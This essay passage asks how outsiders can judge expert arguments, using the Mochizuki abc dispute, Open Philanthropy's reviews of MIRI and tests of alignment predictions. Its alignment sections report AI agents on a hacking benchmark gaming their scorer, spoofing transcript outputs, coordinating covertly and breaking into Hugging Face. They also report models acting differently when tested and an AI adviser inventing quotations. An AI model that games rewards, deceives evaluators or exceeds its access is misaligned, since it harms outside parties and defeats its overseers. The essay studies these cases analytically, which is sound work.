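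In July 2018, Mochizuki complained in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)* (2018) that Scholze and Stix had raised rather vague doubts without rigorously proving their negative claims. He has maintained that his critics misunderstand the theory, and his *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) has a long section on "mathematical misunderstandings", including the question of when two copies of an object count as the same.

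This is a missing-context reply, but it points to a specific mistake the critics allegedly made, so an evaluator can ask for a case where treating the copies as identical gives a wrong answer. Scholze and Stix wanted something similar. They wrote that using the obvious identifications caused no problem that Mochizuki's more complicated ones would have solved.

Mochizuki's reply would also be more convincing if people who studied the theory longer usually came to agree with him. Some have, but in the Reciprocity Project's *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory*, a mathematician describes spending a few years on the theory, visiting Mochizuki several times, and finally agreeing with Scholze and Stix's basic criticisms.

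In 2020, Mochizuki's institute in Kyoto announced that its journal would publish the proof, but this didn't settle the matter. Peter Woit, who writes a blog about mathematics and physics, pointed out in *Latest on abc* that Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor and that two of his colleagues had made the announcement. Even if he kept out of the decision, outsiders had little reason to treat it as independent confirmation. Scholze said his judgement hadn't changed.

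#### Where the dispute stands

Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, takes a third position. Joshi (2024) calls Mochizuki's papers "quite opaque and labyrinthine" but claims to complete the proof. The argument needs to average over many versions of a certain structure, and *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (Joshi, 2025) says Mochizuki never properly shows that there is more than one. Joshi thinks Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that there couldn't be more than one. He also complains that both sides have been reluctant to acknowledge his work in public. His work has not settled the dispute for outsiders, who now have three incompatible expert opinions.

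The most careful recent attempt to check inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) is Project LANA, in which mathematicians at ZEN University in Japan and elsewhere aim to verify it in Lean. They began preparing in 2023. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) reports that in July 2026, many members still couldn't see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it, which is the step Scholze and Stix had attacked in 2018. In its interim report, the group asks why two calculations of the same quantity are "tautologically equivalent", as the argument requires, and how to match one of an algorithm's several possible outputs to the input data.

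The project's members are suspending judgement. They say there may be a gap in the proof, but they can't rule out that they don't understand the theory deeply enough. They can't use Lean to settle this, because someone has to understand a step before they can write it down for a computer.

Mochizuki is also using Lean, partly to communicate the theory. His *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) includes skeletal code for deriving Corollary 3.12 from a claim he numbers 3.11.5. If he completes the code, it will work like a conditional summary, in that anyone who grants 3.11.5 will have to accept the corollary. But critics could then dispute 3.11.5 instead.

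Most mathematicians have stopped following work on the claimed proof of the abc conjecture. Woit wrote in *ABC is Still a Conjecture* that only a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham still defends the proof. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that hardly any expert wants to discuss it. The article also describes the work of Benjamin Collas, a mathematician in Kyoto who finds many of the theory's concepts useful. He is organising an international research year for 2027 and 2028 on ideas outside the disputed part.

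### What differed between the three cases

| | Perelman | Hales | Mochizuki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could independent people explain the proof? | Yes, three teams wrote it out | They could explain the method but not check every calculation | Supporters say they can, but many LANA members still can't follow one step |
| What happened when people found a problem? | The teams repaired it with Perelman's methods | Hales and his colleagues had a computer check everything | Mochizuki said his critics had misunderstood |
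| Did the methods give other results? | Yes, including the more general conjecture | Yes, including a related conjecture about the space around a ball | Yes, but those that use the disputed step can't confirm it |

For the last row, it matters whether a result depends on Corollary 3.12. Fesenko lists a 2022 paper, written with Mochizuki and others, that derives explicit numerical estimates from IUT. If the corollary is wrong, results that depend on it may be wrong too, so they can't provide independent support. Mochizuki's earlier results don't have this problem, and Scholze and Stix call one of them striking and use it themselves. His record was a good reason to spend time on his papers, but it couldn't replace the missing explanation.

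An evaluator would also have needed patience, because in early 2004 nobody had published a complete account of Perelman's proof either. But his readers were gradually getting further, while Mochizuki's readers got stuck at the same place in 2018 and 2026. Three cases are too few to show how long an evaluator should wait, but fourteen years is clearly long enough to ask why so few people outside the original circle can explain the step.

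### A funder tries to judge MIRI

The best-documented attempt to evaluate difficult alignment research concerns MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. In 2012, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky published a long critique explaining why he wouldn't recommend donating to it. He argued that developers might build AI as a "tool" that, like Google Maps, works out an answer and leaves people to act on it. Ngo defended a more careful version of this idea in 2021. Karnofsky also looked for signs of quality that he could judge without settling the argument, such as impressive achievements or endorsements from accomplished people, and found too few.

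Karnofsky nevertheless became more interested in the subject. He went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. Informal conversations with MIRI helped persuade Open Philanthropy's staff to investigate the risks of AI. In 2016 they had to decide whether to fund MIRI's technical research, which they found especially hard to evaluate because few people had the right background.

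#### Who reviewed what

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. All five came from a programme called Agent Foundations, which studied idealised reasoning mathematically. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to prove or compute. For example, you might give a 10% chance that some distant digit of π is a 7, although the digit is already fixed. The fifth was about how a system could reason reliably about systems like itself.

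Four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) read the papers, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers then met for a full day to compare their impressions.

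The advisers considered whether the research would make advanced AI safer and how much progress MIRI had made. Open Philanthropy brought in the academics mainly to help judge MIRI's progress. This made sense because a computer scientist can judge whether a theorem is hard to prove without having thought about whether it matters for AI safety.

The advisers mostly doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's language models, produced transformative AI within 20 years. The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one paper was a notable exception and another got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy summarised the total output as what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

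In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts responded to the papers.

#### When a bad review was expected

Before the reviews, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed unless they had much more time for discussion, whether or not it had made substantial progress. The prediction was largely right, but by MIRI's own account it would probably have been right even if the research were poor.

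An example with invented numbers shows how a funder should interpret this. Suppose a reviewer has an 80% chance of being unimpressed by strong research in an unfamiliar field, and a 95% chance of being unimpressed by weak research. Before the review, the funder thinks the research is equally likely to be strong or weak.

| Review | Chance if the research is strong | Chance if it is weak | Funder's confidence that it is strong |
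|---|---|---|---|
| Unimpressed | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Enthusiastic | 20% | 5% | 80% |

One unimpressed review would barely lower the funder's confidence. A dozen would lower it to 11% if the reviewers reacted independently, but if they all lacked the same background, the later reviews would add little evidence to the first. Anyone who believes MIRI's warning should therefore give the bad reviews less weight and take an enthusiastic review very seriously.

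Open Philanthropy noted that, among its advisers, Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and tended to be the most positive about MIRI. It said that this might come from a deeper understanding. It might also come from selection, as with Field's survey, and Open Philanthropy had no way to tell these explanations apart.

#### The two grants

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It might well have given nothing if it had relied on the technical reviews alone, but it had several other reasons to make a grant.

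- Its staff weren't confident in their own assessment. If the research was better than it looked, funding it could be very valuable, because few other funders would.
- MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give AI the right values since 2001, when almost nobody else was. Karnofsky and his colleagues thought it might do something else useful that they couldn't foresee.
- The grant might bring more researchers into the field and encourage a wider range of approaches.
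- Some MIRI researchers had started to work on machine learning, which the reviewers hadn't assessed.
- MIRI's senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review and deserved some compensation.

The first reason could justify a grant to anyone whose work is hard to understand. Open Philanthropy limited this danger by giving much less than MIRI could have used, and by saying that it probably wouldn't keep renewing its support beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

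The fifth result in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI was "logical induction", a method for dealing with logical uncertainty. MIRI considered it more impressive than its older work, but hadn't yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so none of the outside academics reviewed it. A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety later reviewed it very positively. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because of the researcher's review. It had also funded other AI safety work by then, so it was less worried that a big grant would look like a special endorsement.

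The increase makes sense if enthusiastic reviews are rare and informative. But a funder who keeps looking will eventually find an enthusiast even for weak research. With the numbers in the table, the chance that at least one of 13 independent reviewers likes weak research is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. The comparison is a little unfair to Open Philanthropy, because the new reviewer judged a result that the academics hadn't seen. Karnofsky and his colleagues still doubted the value of MIRI's research on balance, but now thought there was a better case that it had some real chance of being extremely valuable.

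### Research that outsiders could not see

MIRI then made its work much harder to evaluate. MIRI (2017) announced that it was exploring new research directions alongside Agent Foundations. Its *2018 update* (2018) explained that it would keep its research private by default, and that researchers would publish a result only if they had decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. One reason was that the same ideas might help others build dangerous AI sooner. *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that this policy applied to MIRI's research overall.

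MIRI had a serious reason for the policy, and Yudkowsky later gave Ngo much the same reason for withholding his specifics. But the policy took away the kind of evidence that had persuaded Open Philanthropy to increase its grant. An outside reviewer could change the funder's mind about logical induction only because MIRI had shared the work. Secrecy also prevents the kind of help Perelman got from strangers, who could repair his proof because they could read it.

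In December 2020, MIRI reported that the research it had started in 2017 had largely failed, in the sense that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. MIRI deserves credit for saying so, since outsiders couldn't have found out for themselves. But outsiders still can't check whether the research failed because the underlying ideas were wrong or because the researchers had a good plan and too little time.

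#### Did the reviewers get it right?

The failure tells us little about whether the sceptical reviewers of 2016 had judged the five results correctly, because they had assessed Agent Foundations and the programme that failed was a different one. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was for general support, so MIRI could spend it on either programme. The reviewers' doubts about relevance have held up better, because deep learning has since produced far more capable AI systems, whose developers did not need MIRI's theory to build them.

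The outcome also can't show whether the grants were a mistake. Open Philanthropy said only that MIRI might be extremely valuable, not that it would probably succeed. Suppose a good long-shot grant has a 10% chance of a huge success, while a bad one has a 2% chance. A funder who thinks a grant is equally likely to be good or bad should lower their confidence that it was good from 50% to only 48% after it fails.

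After 30 independent grants of the same kind, all of them failures, that confidence should fall to 7%. A funder can therefore learn from many long shots whether it is choosing them well, but only if it decides in advance what would count as a success. Deciding this is especially hard for research like MIRI's, because the people best placed to recognise a success may be the ones who asked for the money.

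## Have alignment claims that were once hard to convey been borne out?

Alignment researchers have made some claims that once seemed obscure or far-fetched but can now be compared with how AI systems behave. These claims are smaller than arguments about human extinction, which nobody can settle by waiting for the outcome.

### Problems that leaders don't understand

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) that the least understood problems may be the most dangerous. He assumes that company leaders and policymakers will hold back an AI system while they can see an unsolved safety problem, but not for a problem they don't understand. Solving a problem they do understand therefore removes a reason to wait and leaves less time to solve the others.

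Suppose leaders understand problem A but not problem B, and release a powerful AI as soon as researchers have solved every problem the leaders know about.

| What researchers do | They solve A in | They solve B in | Leaders release the AI in | Is B solved by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 5 | No |
| Put more people on A | Year 3 | Year 8 | Year 3 | No |
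| Put more people on B | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 5 | No |
| Explain B to the leaders | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 8 | Yes |

Extra work on problem A makes matters worse by bringing the release forward two years. Explaining problem B to the leaders gives researchers time to finish, so Dai thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

The example treats A and B as separate, but researchers may have to solve A before they can make progress on B. Dai attributes this objection to Christiano, who thought that aligning current models could teach researchers what they need to know to align stronger ones. Dai replies that there may be even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

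Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the leaders in the example release the AI in year 4 regardless, putting more people on A is the only option in the table that helps. Dai replied that his argument would still apply to whichever problems really do delay a release.

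Events in 2026 partly supported both sides. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then deactivated the main model involved and later announced a temporary slowdown, much as Dai would expect once a problem is obvious. But the general problem had been visible for months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions when given hard tasks. OpenAI still launched tens of thousands of agents in July without properly isolating them from one another.

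The commenter who brought up the Pentagon contract also worried that legible problems might be legible because they matter. In that case, following Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent work to "fruitless navel-gazing". Problems also tend to be easier to solve once people can demonstrate them in experiments, so the best time to work on a problem may be just after it becomes legible.

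### Can anyone name an example?

The commenter who worried about navel-gazing challenged Dai to name an alignment problem, other than the need for alignment itself, that had once seemed obscure and was now plainly important. Dai had deliberately left examples out of his post because readers who didn't understand an illegible problem would probably dismiss it as unreal. That worry is reasonable for problems that are still illegible, but not for ones that have since become clear.

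Dai later listed the problems he had worked on in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). They include the possibility that people could influence universes much larger than our own, the corrupting effect of the power that AI could give people, and AI systems that manipulate people, whether or not anyone intended it. He said, without specifying which, that some of the problems had become more legible, perhaps partly because of him, while others remained largely illegible to many important groups.

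Manipulation looks like the best candidate for a hard-to-convey concern that has been borne out. Most people can understand a news story about a chatbot that flatters its users or encourages their delusions. Influence over larger universes is as hard to explain as ever. It may still be important, but Dai's list can't show that obscure problems usually turn out to matter when we don't yet know whether the most obscure ones on it do.

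Dai hoped that AI advisers might one day explain such problems to the people in charge. In an early attempt, someone asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to comment on the discussion under his first post, and it invented a contribution from Christiano. After being corrected, it apologised, then summarised in detail arguments that other well-known researchers hadn't made there either. Newer models may do better, but a leader who relied on an adviser like this couldn't tell real arguments from invented ones.

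Three older, narrower claims are a better answer to the challenge. Alignment researchers predicted that AI systems would exploit flaws in whatever their developers rewarded, seek access and resources as a means to other goals, and behave differently when they knew they were being tested.

### Exploiting flaws in a reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and two others, imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess. The robot could switch off its vision instead of cleaning. The general argument is that developers can only reward what they can measure, and a more capable system will find more ways to score well without doing what they wanted.

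The agents that attacked Hugging Face went to great lengths to get a good score. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

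The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proves the attack worked. Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness couldn't be used that way.

1. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. They noticed that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board.
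2. Within hours, they worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task.
3. They didn't think this was enough. From a paper about ExploitGym, they concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way.
4. They tried to get round the scorer by replacing the target software with an easier version, tampering with their transcripts, and finding out how the scoring worked.
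5. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer. About 700 agents took part.

OpenAI hadn't switched on the check that the agents were trying to fool. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags they had generated on the first evening.

This is strong evidence that current systems will exploit flaws in how people score them, and will sometimes do great harm in the process. The cause of the behaviour is less clear. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter quoted an estimate that 30–40% of the programs in ExploitGym were impossible to exploit as intended. The commenter also pointed out that the agents had been told to hack, and that impossible tasks are a well-known way to make AI systems cheat. The same agents might have behaved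 much better on tasks they could complete honestly.

An experiment could test this by giving the same model possible and impossible tasks, but the investigators couldn't run it because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model. OpenAI also left some important questions out of the investigation, including how the behaviour arose during training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A much more capable system might need to cheat less often because it could solve more tasks, but it might also cheat in ways that nobody notices.

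### Seeking access and resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess could be dangerous. Unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do this even without a desire for power, because staying on and having more computers would help it win at chess.

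This is an early version of instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that "in the old days" this idea was one of the points where people he argued with got stuck, but that most of the people he talked to now had other objections. So at least some readers accepted the idea before there was much evidence from real systems.

The Hugging Face attack provides such evidence. Nobody had told the agents to seek passwords or servers. They used login details left exposed on the internet, uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's server reveal other files, and eventually ran their own code on the company's machines. They also gained administrator access to OpenAI's package store. Their written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the group's research into cheating. Of the 533 agents that had been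 on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part.

Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had mostly wanted to understand the scorer, since many were already sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Either motive fits Omohundro's argument, because in both cases the agents wanted access as a means to another goal.

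His prediction about staying switched on was less accurate. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs, or took risks that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. "Recruiter" agents looked for volunteers among those that had little time left or expected to be disqualified anyway. A defender of the theory can say that self-preservation is only useful when it serves an agent's goal, and that these agents cared about the group's success. This explanation is consistent with the theory, but few people would have predicted that the agents would care about the group.

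The attack also doesn't show that the agents wanted lasting power. METR wrote in June 2026 that it knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The July agents took far more access than anyone had given them, but they used it to pass a test. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join, and the agent that had found the login details vetoed a plan to trick people at Hugging Face.

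Omohundro's argument applies to any system that pursues a goal well enough, so its supporters expect the danger to grow as systems become more capable. METR's findings are at least consistent with this. METR concluded from its assessment of February and March that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't yet hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down, but METR expected more robust ones to become substantially more plausible within months.

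### Behaving differently during a test

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI with dangerous goals might cooperate while weak and turn on people once it was strong enough to win. He called this a "treacherous turn", and this possibility is why pessimists think the most important test of an AI comes too late.

To behave well only during tests, an AI must be able to recognise them, and some models can. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model, described it remarking during tests that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed some of the internal signals linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more in certain tests. This suggests that recognising a test improved its behaviour, although suppressing such signals can have other effects. It doesn't show that the model was hiding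 a plan, since people can also behave better when watched without having one, as when drivers slow down near a police car.

The Hugging Face agents knew from the start that they were taking a test, so the investigators can't compare their behavior with and without that knowledge. But the agents did change what they showed an evaluator, by developing a way to appear to run one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts contain false results produced this way. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators noticed were small tests of the technique, though they couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

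The agents mostly tried to fool the automated scorer. In a shorter summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They discussed their cheating openly in their written reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. This openness made the investigation possible, but people can't count on future systems making the same mistake.

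METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) describes 25 cases in which agents combined deception with going beyond their instructions. In five of them, an agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitoring software or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 25 cases. But monitoring only helps if someone uses it, and according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

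The most worrying part of Bostrom's claim, that an AI system might behave well now because it plans to turn on people later, is the hardest to check. Researchers can only count the deceptions they discover, and a system that could deceive them reliably would never appear in the count. The 2026 evidence shows that AI systems have some of the abilities and motives Bostrom described, but it doesn't show that any system is carrying out such a plan.

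### Yudkowsky's misses

Picking three claims that came true can make a group of forecasters look good. Yudkowsky has also made some serious mistakes, and he admitted one in his second conversation with Ngo.

Yudkowsky had written a great deal about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and then uses its new abilities to improve itself further. By 2021, AI had become much more powerful without it, because companies had trained large neural networks on enormous numbers of chips. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had concentrated on an interesting way for AI to advance and missed a more boring one. He called this a foreseeable mistake and said he could plausibly be wrong about other things in similar ways.

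But he denied that it refuted what he had said about recursive self-improvement. He distinguished a wrong argument from "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter". For example, a company that fails because it can't hire enough programmers doesn't disprove its founder's theory about how to serve a million customers. He said he had always presented self-improvement as the way an already capable AI would become far more capable, and he still expected that to happen.

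Ngo replied that a forecast can be wrong even if the theory behind it is right, because the forecast also assumes that nothing else will happen first and make the theory less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said he had learned to state such assumptions out loud. Ngo thought that even if Yudkowsky's argument about consequentialism contained no mistake, another surprising advance might likewise make it less relevant before anyone builds a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky agreed that another surprise was possible, but said that expecting one to bring a particular benefit was like expecting to win the lottery because the first number matched.

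Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected Yudkowsky's earlier mistakes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a post that warned against relying too heavily on Yudkowsky's estimates. The first three rows below come from that post, and the other two come from Yudkowsky's first conversation with Ngo.

| Year | What Yudkowsky expected | Date he gave | What happened |
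|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology would arrive suddenly and kill everyone by default | 2010 at the latest | It didn't arrive |
| 2001 | His small team would build an AI that surpassed humans | 2005–2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | It didn't |
| 2008 | A few programmers with little computing power would have an insight and build an AI that rapidly rewrote itself | None | Progress has instead taken huge amounts of computing power and data |
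| 2008 | An AI wouldn't need separate training for each kind of task, as Hanson thought | None | GPT-3 generalised even more widely than Yudkowsky had argued |
| 2021 | Adding more layers to models like GPT-3 wouldn't be enough to produce "a true AGI" | None | Unclear |

AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Yudkowsky doubted that adding layers would be enough to reach "true AGI" because he thought GPT-3 relied on memorised shallow patterns. Developers have since made their networks much larger, but they have also trained them to carry out long tasks. METR reports that agents can now finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Because Yudkowsky didn't define "true AGI", this progress doesn't settle whether he was right. His supporters can say that it took more than extra layers,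 and his critics can say that the basic method went much further than he expected.

#### What Garfinkel took back

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He also thought there was about a 50% chance he would want to correct something, and he made several corrections after a long discussion with readers.

- He had concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other clever people who had spent a long time on AI risk. He later agreed that his examples didn't do enough to support this.
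- He should have explained how he chose them. He had read old papers and mailing lists, formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record, and written down the cases that came to mind first.
- One of his examples was that Yudkowsky had relied too much on the kind of argument that uses money pumps. Commenters suggested a more favourable reading, and Garfinkel said he might drop the example.

He still thought that Yudkowsky tended to make dramatic and overconfident predictions. He considered the nanotechnology forecast especially relevant, even though Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made it, because it closely resembled Yudkowsky's later view of AI.

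One critic replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people who never make bold claims have few mistakes to find. This is a good reason to take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously, but a much weaker reason to adopt his probabilities, because someone can be among the first to notice a danger and still overestimate it. Garfinkel thought that AI risk was already widely accepted among his readers, so they now mainly needed to know whether the chance of disaster was nearer 5% or 99%.

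### Why the record is hard to score

Yudkowsky's clearest failures in the table are the two predictions he gave dates for. If he had said only that nanotechnology would arrive suddenly one day, nobody could call him wrong yet. Counting failures therefore puts people who make specific predictions at a disadvantage. Omohundro and Bostrom didn't say when AI systems would start breaking into computers or adjusting their behaviour in tests, so their predictions could hardly have failed by 2026.

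Vague claims are also too easy to count as successes. An agent that asks for more memory to finish a calculation is seeking resources as a means to a goal, but nobody would regard this as a warning of catastrophe. The theory has no threshold for how much resource-seeking counts as evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, one LessWrong commenter wrote that people had predicted the general pattern long ago, but admitted to not having foreseen the details, such as recruiters persuading other agents to sacrifice themselves. One of the investigators published an essay about the attack called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

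Both supporters and critics choose their examples after the outcomes are known. If someone made 30 forecasts and got half of them right, a supporter could accurately list 15 successes and a critic could accurately list 15 failures. A fair score would need to include every forecast, even forgotten ones. Garfinkel didn't want to spend the time on a full count of Yudkowsky's forecasts, and a count for a whole field would be even harder because someone would have to decide whose claims to include.

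A successful prediction is also weak evidence for a theory if other people expected the same thing for simpler reasons. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the pessimists' theory is right, and that the theory made it 95% likely that AI systems would cheat for a better score. Someone who had never heard of the theory might have put the chance at 85%, having seen schools teach to the test and salespeople chase bonuses. Seeing AI systems cheat should then raise the evaluator's confidence in the theory to only

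$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.85} \approx 53\%.$$

If other people had thought the result only 20% likely, it would have raised the evaluator's confidence to 83%. Cheating for a score is therefore good evidence about how AI systems behave, but it does little to support a deep theory of intelligence. The agents' willingness to attack an outside company may support it more strongly, since fewer people expected it.

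Even if one claim is borne out, that may also tell us little about the next. Yudkowsky argued that an AI can't become excellent at science without also becoming good at taking over the world, but the behavior of the July agents doesn't test this, because OpenAI had asked them to hack. The investigators found that all or nearly all of the agents involved had started with ExploitGym tasks. Yudkowsky's claim would have much better support if an AI that had only learned biology or mathematics turned out to be just as good at breaking into companies.

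The attack also fits the long intermediate period that Barnett and colleagues expect, in which people can still notice problems and fix them. In July, the agents misbehaved much as the pessimists had feared, but Hugging Face cut off their access and the investigators could read most of their reasoning. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether people will still be able to do this with much more capable systems.

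## Which tests can an evaluator apply without mastering the background?

Evaluators who can't follow an argument can still learn from a test, provided that sound arguments pass it more often than weak ones. Suppose an evaluator thinks an argument is 20% likely to be sound, which means odds of 1 to 4. After each test, they should multiply those odds by

$$\frac{\text{chance of this result if the argument is sound}}{\text{chance of this result if the argument is weak}}.$$

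Suppose an evaluator raises an objection, and the person making the argument replies that the evaluator is missing context. If 90% of people with sound arguments would reply this way, and so would 90% of people with weak ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the reply doesn't change the odds that the argument is sound.

A spot check is more informative. The evaluator, not the arguer, picks a few steps and examines each one closely. Suppose a sound argument passes each check 95% of the time, because evaluators occasionally misjudge a good step, and a weak argument passes 60% of the time. Five passes multiply the odds that the argument is sound by (0.95 / 0.60)⁵, or about 10.

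| Result | Odds multiplied by | Confidence that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| A missing-context reply | 1 | 20% |
| Five checks passed | 10 | 71% |
| Four passed, one failed | 0.8 | 16% |
| Three passed, two failed | 0.06 | 2% |

One failure outweighs four passes because weak arguments fail a check eight times as often as sound ones. The table also assumes that the checks are independent. If all five steps come from the one chapter that a careful colleague edited, the later passes add less evidence.

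Nobody knows what percentage of strong or weak arguments about AI would pass a given test. But before running a test, an evaluator can ask whether someone with a weak argument would do as well on it as someone with a strong one. If so, the test isn't worth running, because its result wouldn't help distinguish between them.

### Choosing between rival experts

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad ways to decide whom to believe when experts disagree. You can try to settle the question yourself, or try to work out which expert is more reliable. The philosopher Alvin Goldman takes the second approach in *Experts* (2001) and lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use.

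- The experts' arguments. A novice usually can't check the premises, but may notice that one expert has an answer to every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Speed and polish are less reliable signs, because people can practise them.
- Agreement from other experts.
- Other experts' opinions of the two rivals, including formal qualifications.
- Interests and biases. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those with funding from drug companies did.
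- Track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence of all.

Evaluators can easily overrate agreement among experts. Suppose an expert is 80% likely to accept a claim if it is true and 40% likely if it is false. Learning that the expert accepts it doubles the odds that it is true. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same view independently doubles them again. But followers who believe whatever the first expert believes add no evidence, however many there are. Goldman shows that a follower who agrees only some of the time also adds none if they are no more likely to agree when the expert is right than when the expert is wrong.

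An expert's agreement can be extra evidence even if they learned the argument from a colleague, because an expert who looked hard for objections might have caught a mistake if there was one. Christiano has rejected other parts of Yudkowsky's case, so his agreement that AI may well take control from humanity should count for more than the agreement of several of Yudkowsky's admirers.

Goldman points out that a novice can judge parts of a track record without already knowing the right answers, because some answers become obvious later. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see. The claim that AI systems would cheat for a better score has become easy to check in the same way. This test can't help with the claim that AI will kill everyone, because if that claim ever becomes easy to check,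 it will be too late to use the result.

Evidence about bias also has limits. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a novice should do if every available expert may be biased, or if the novice can't tell which ones are. This is a realistic worry in alignment, where some experts earn their living by building AI and others by warning about it.

### When it takes an expert to find an expert

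In some fields, outsiders can easily test who is an expert. They can hand an axe-thrower an axe and see whether it hits the target. Other fields have no such test but are linked to a field that has one. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a power station works. *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (Nguyen, 2020) calls a field a "cognitive island" if it has neither such a test nor a link to a field with one. Nguyen considers morality and art the most likely examples. He suggests the term "cognitive swamp" for a field that is nearly as isolated, such as high-end finance before the mortgage crash.

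Mathematicians can check the theorems in alignment research, and machine-learning researchers can repeat its experiments. But neither group can say with much authority whether a theorem will matter for an AI that nobody has built.

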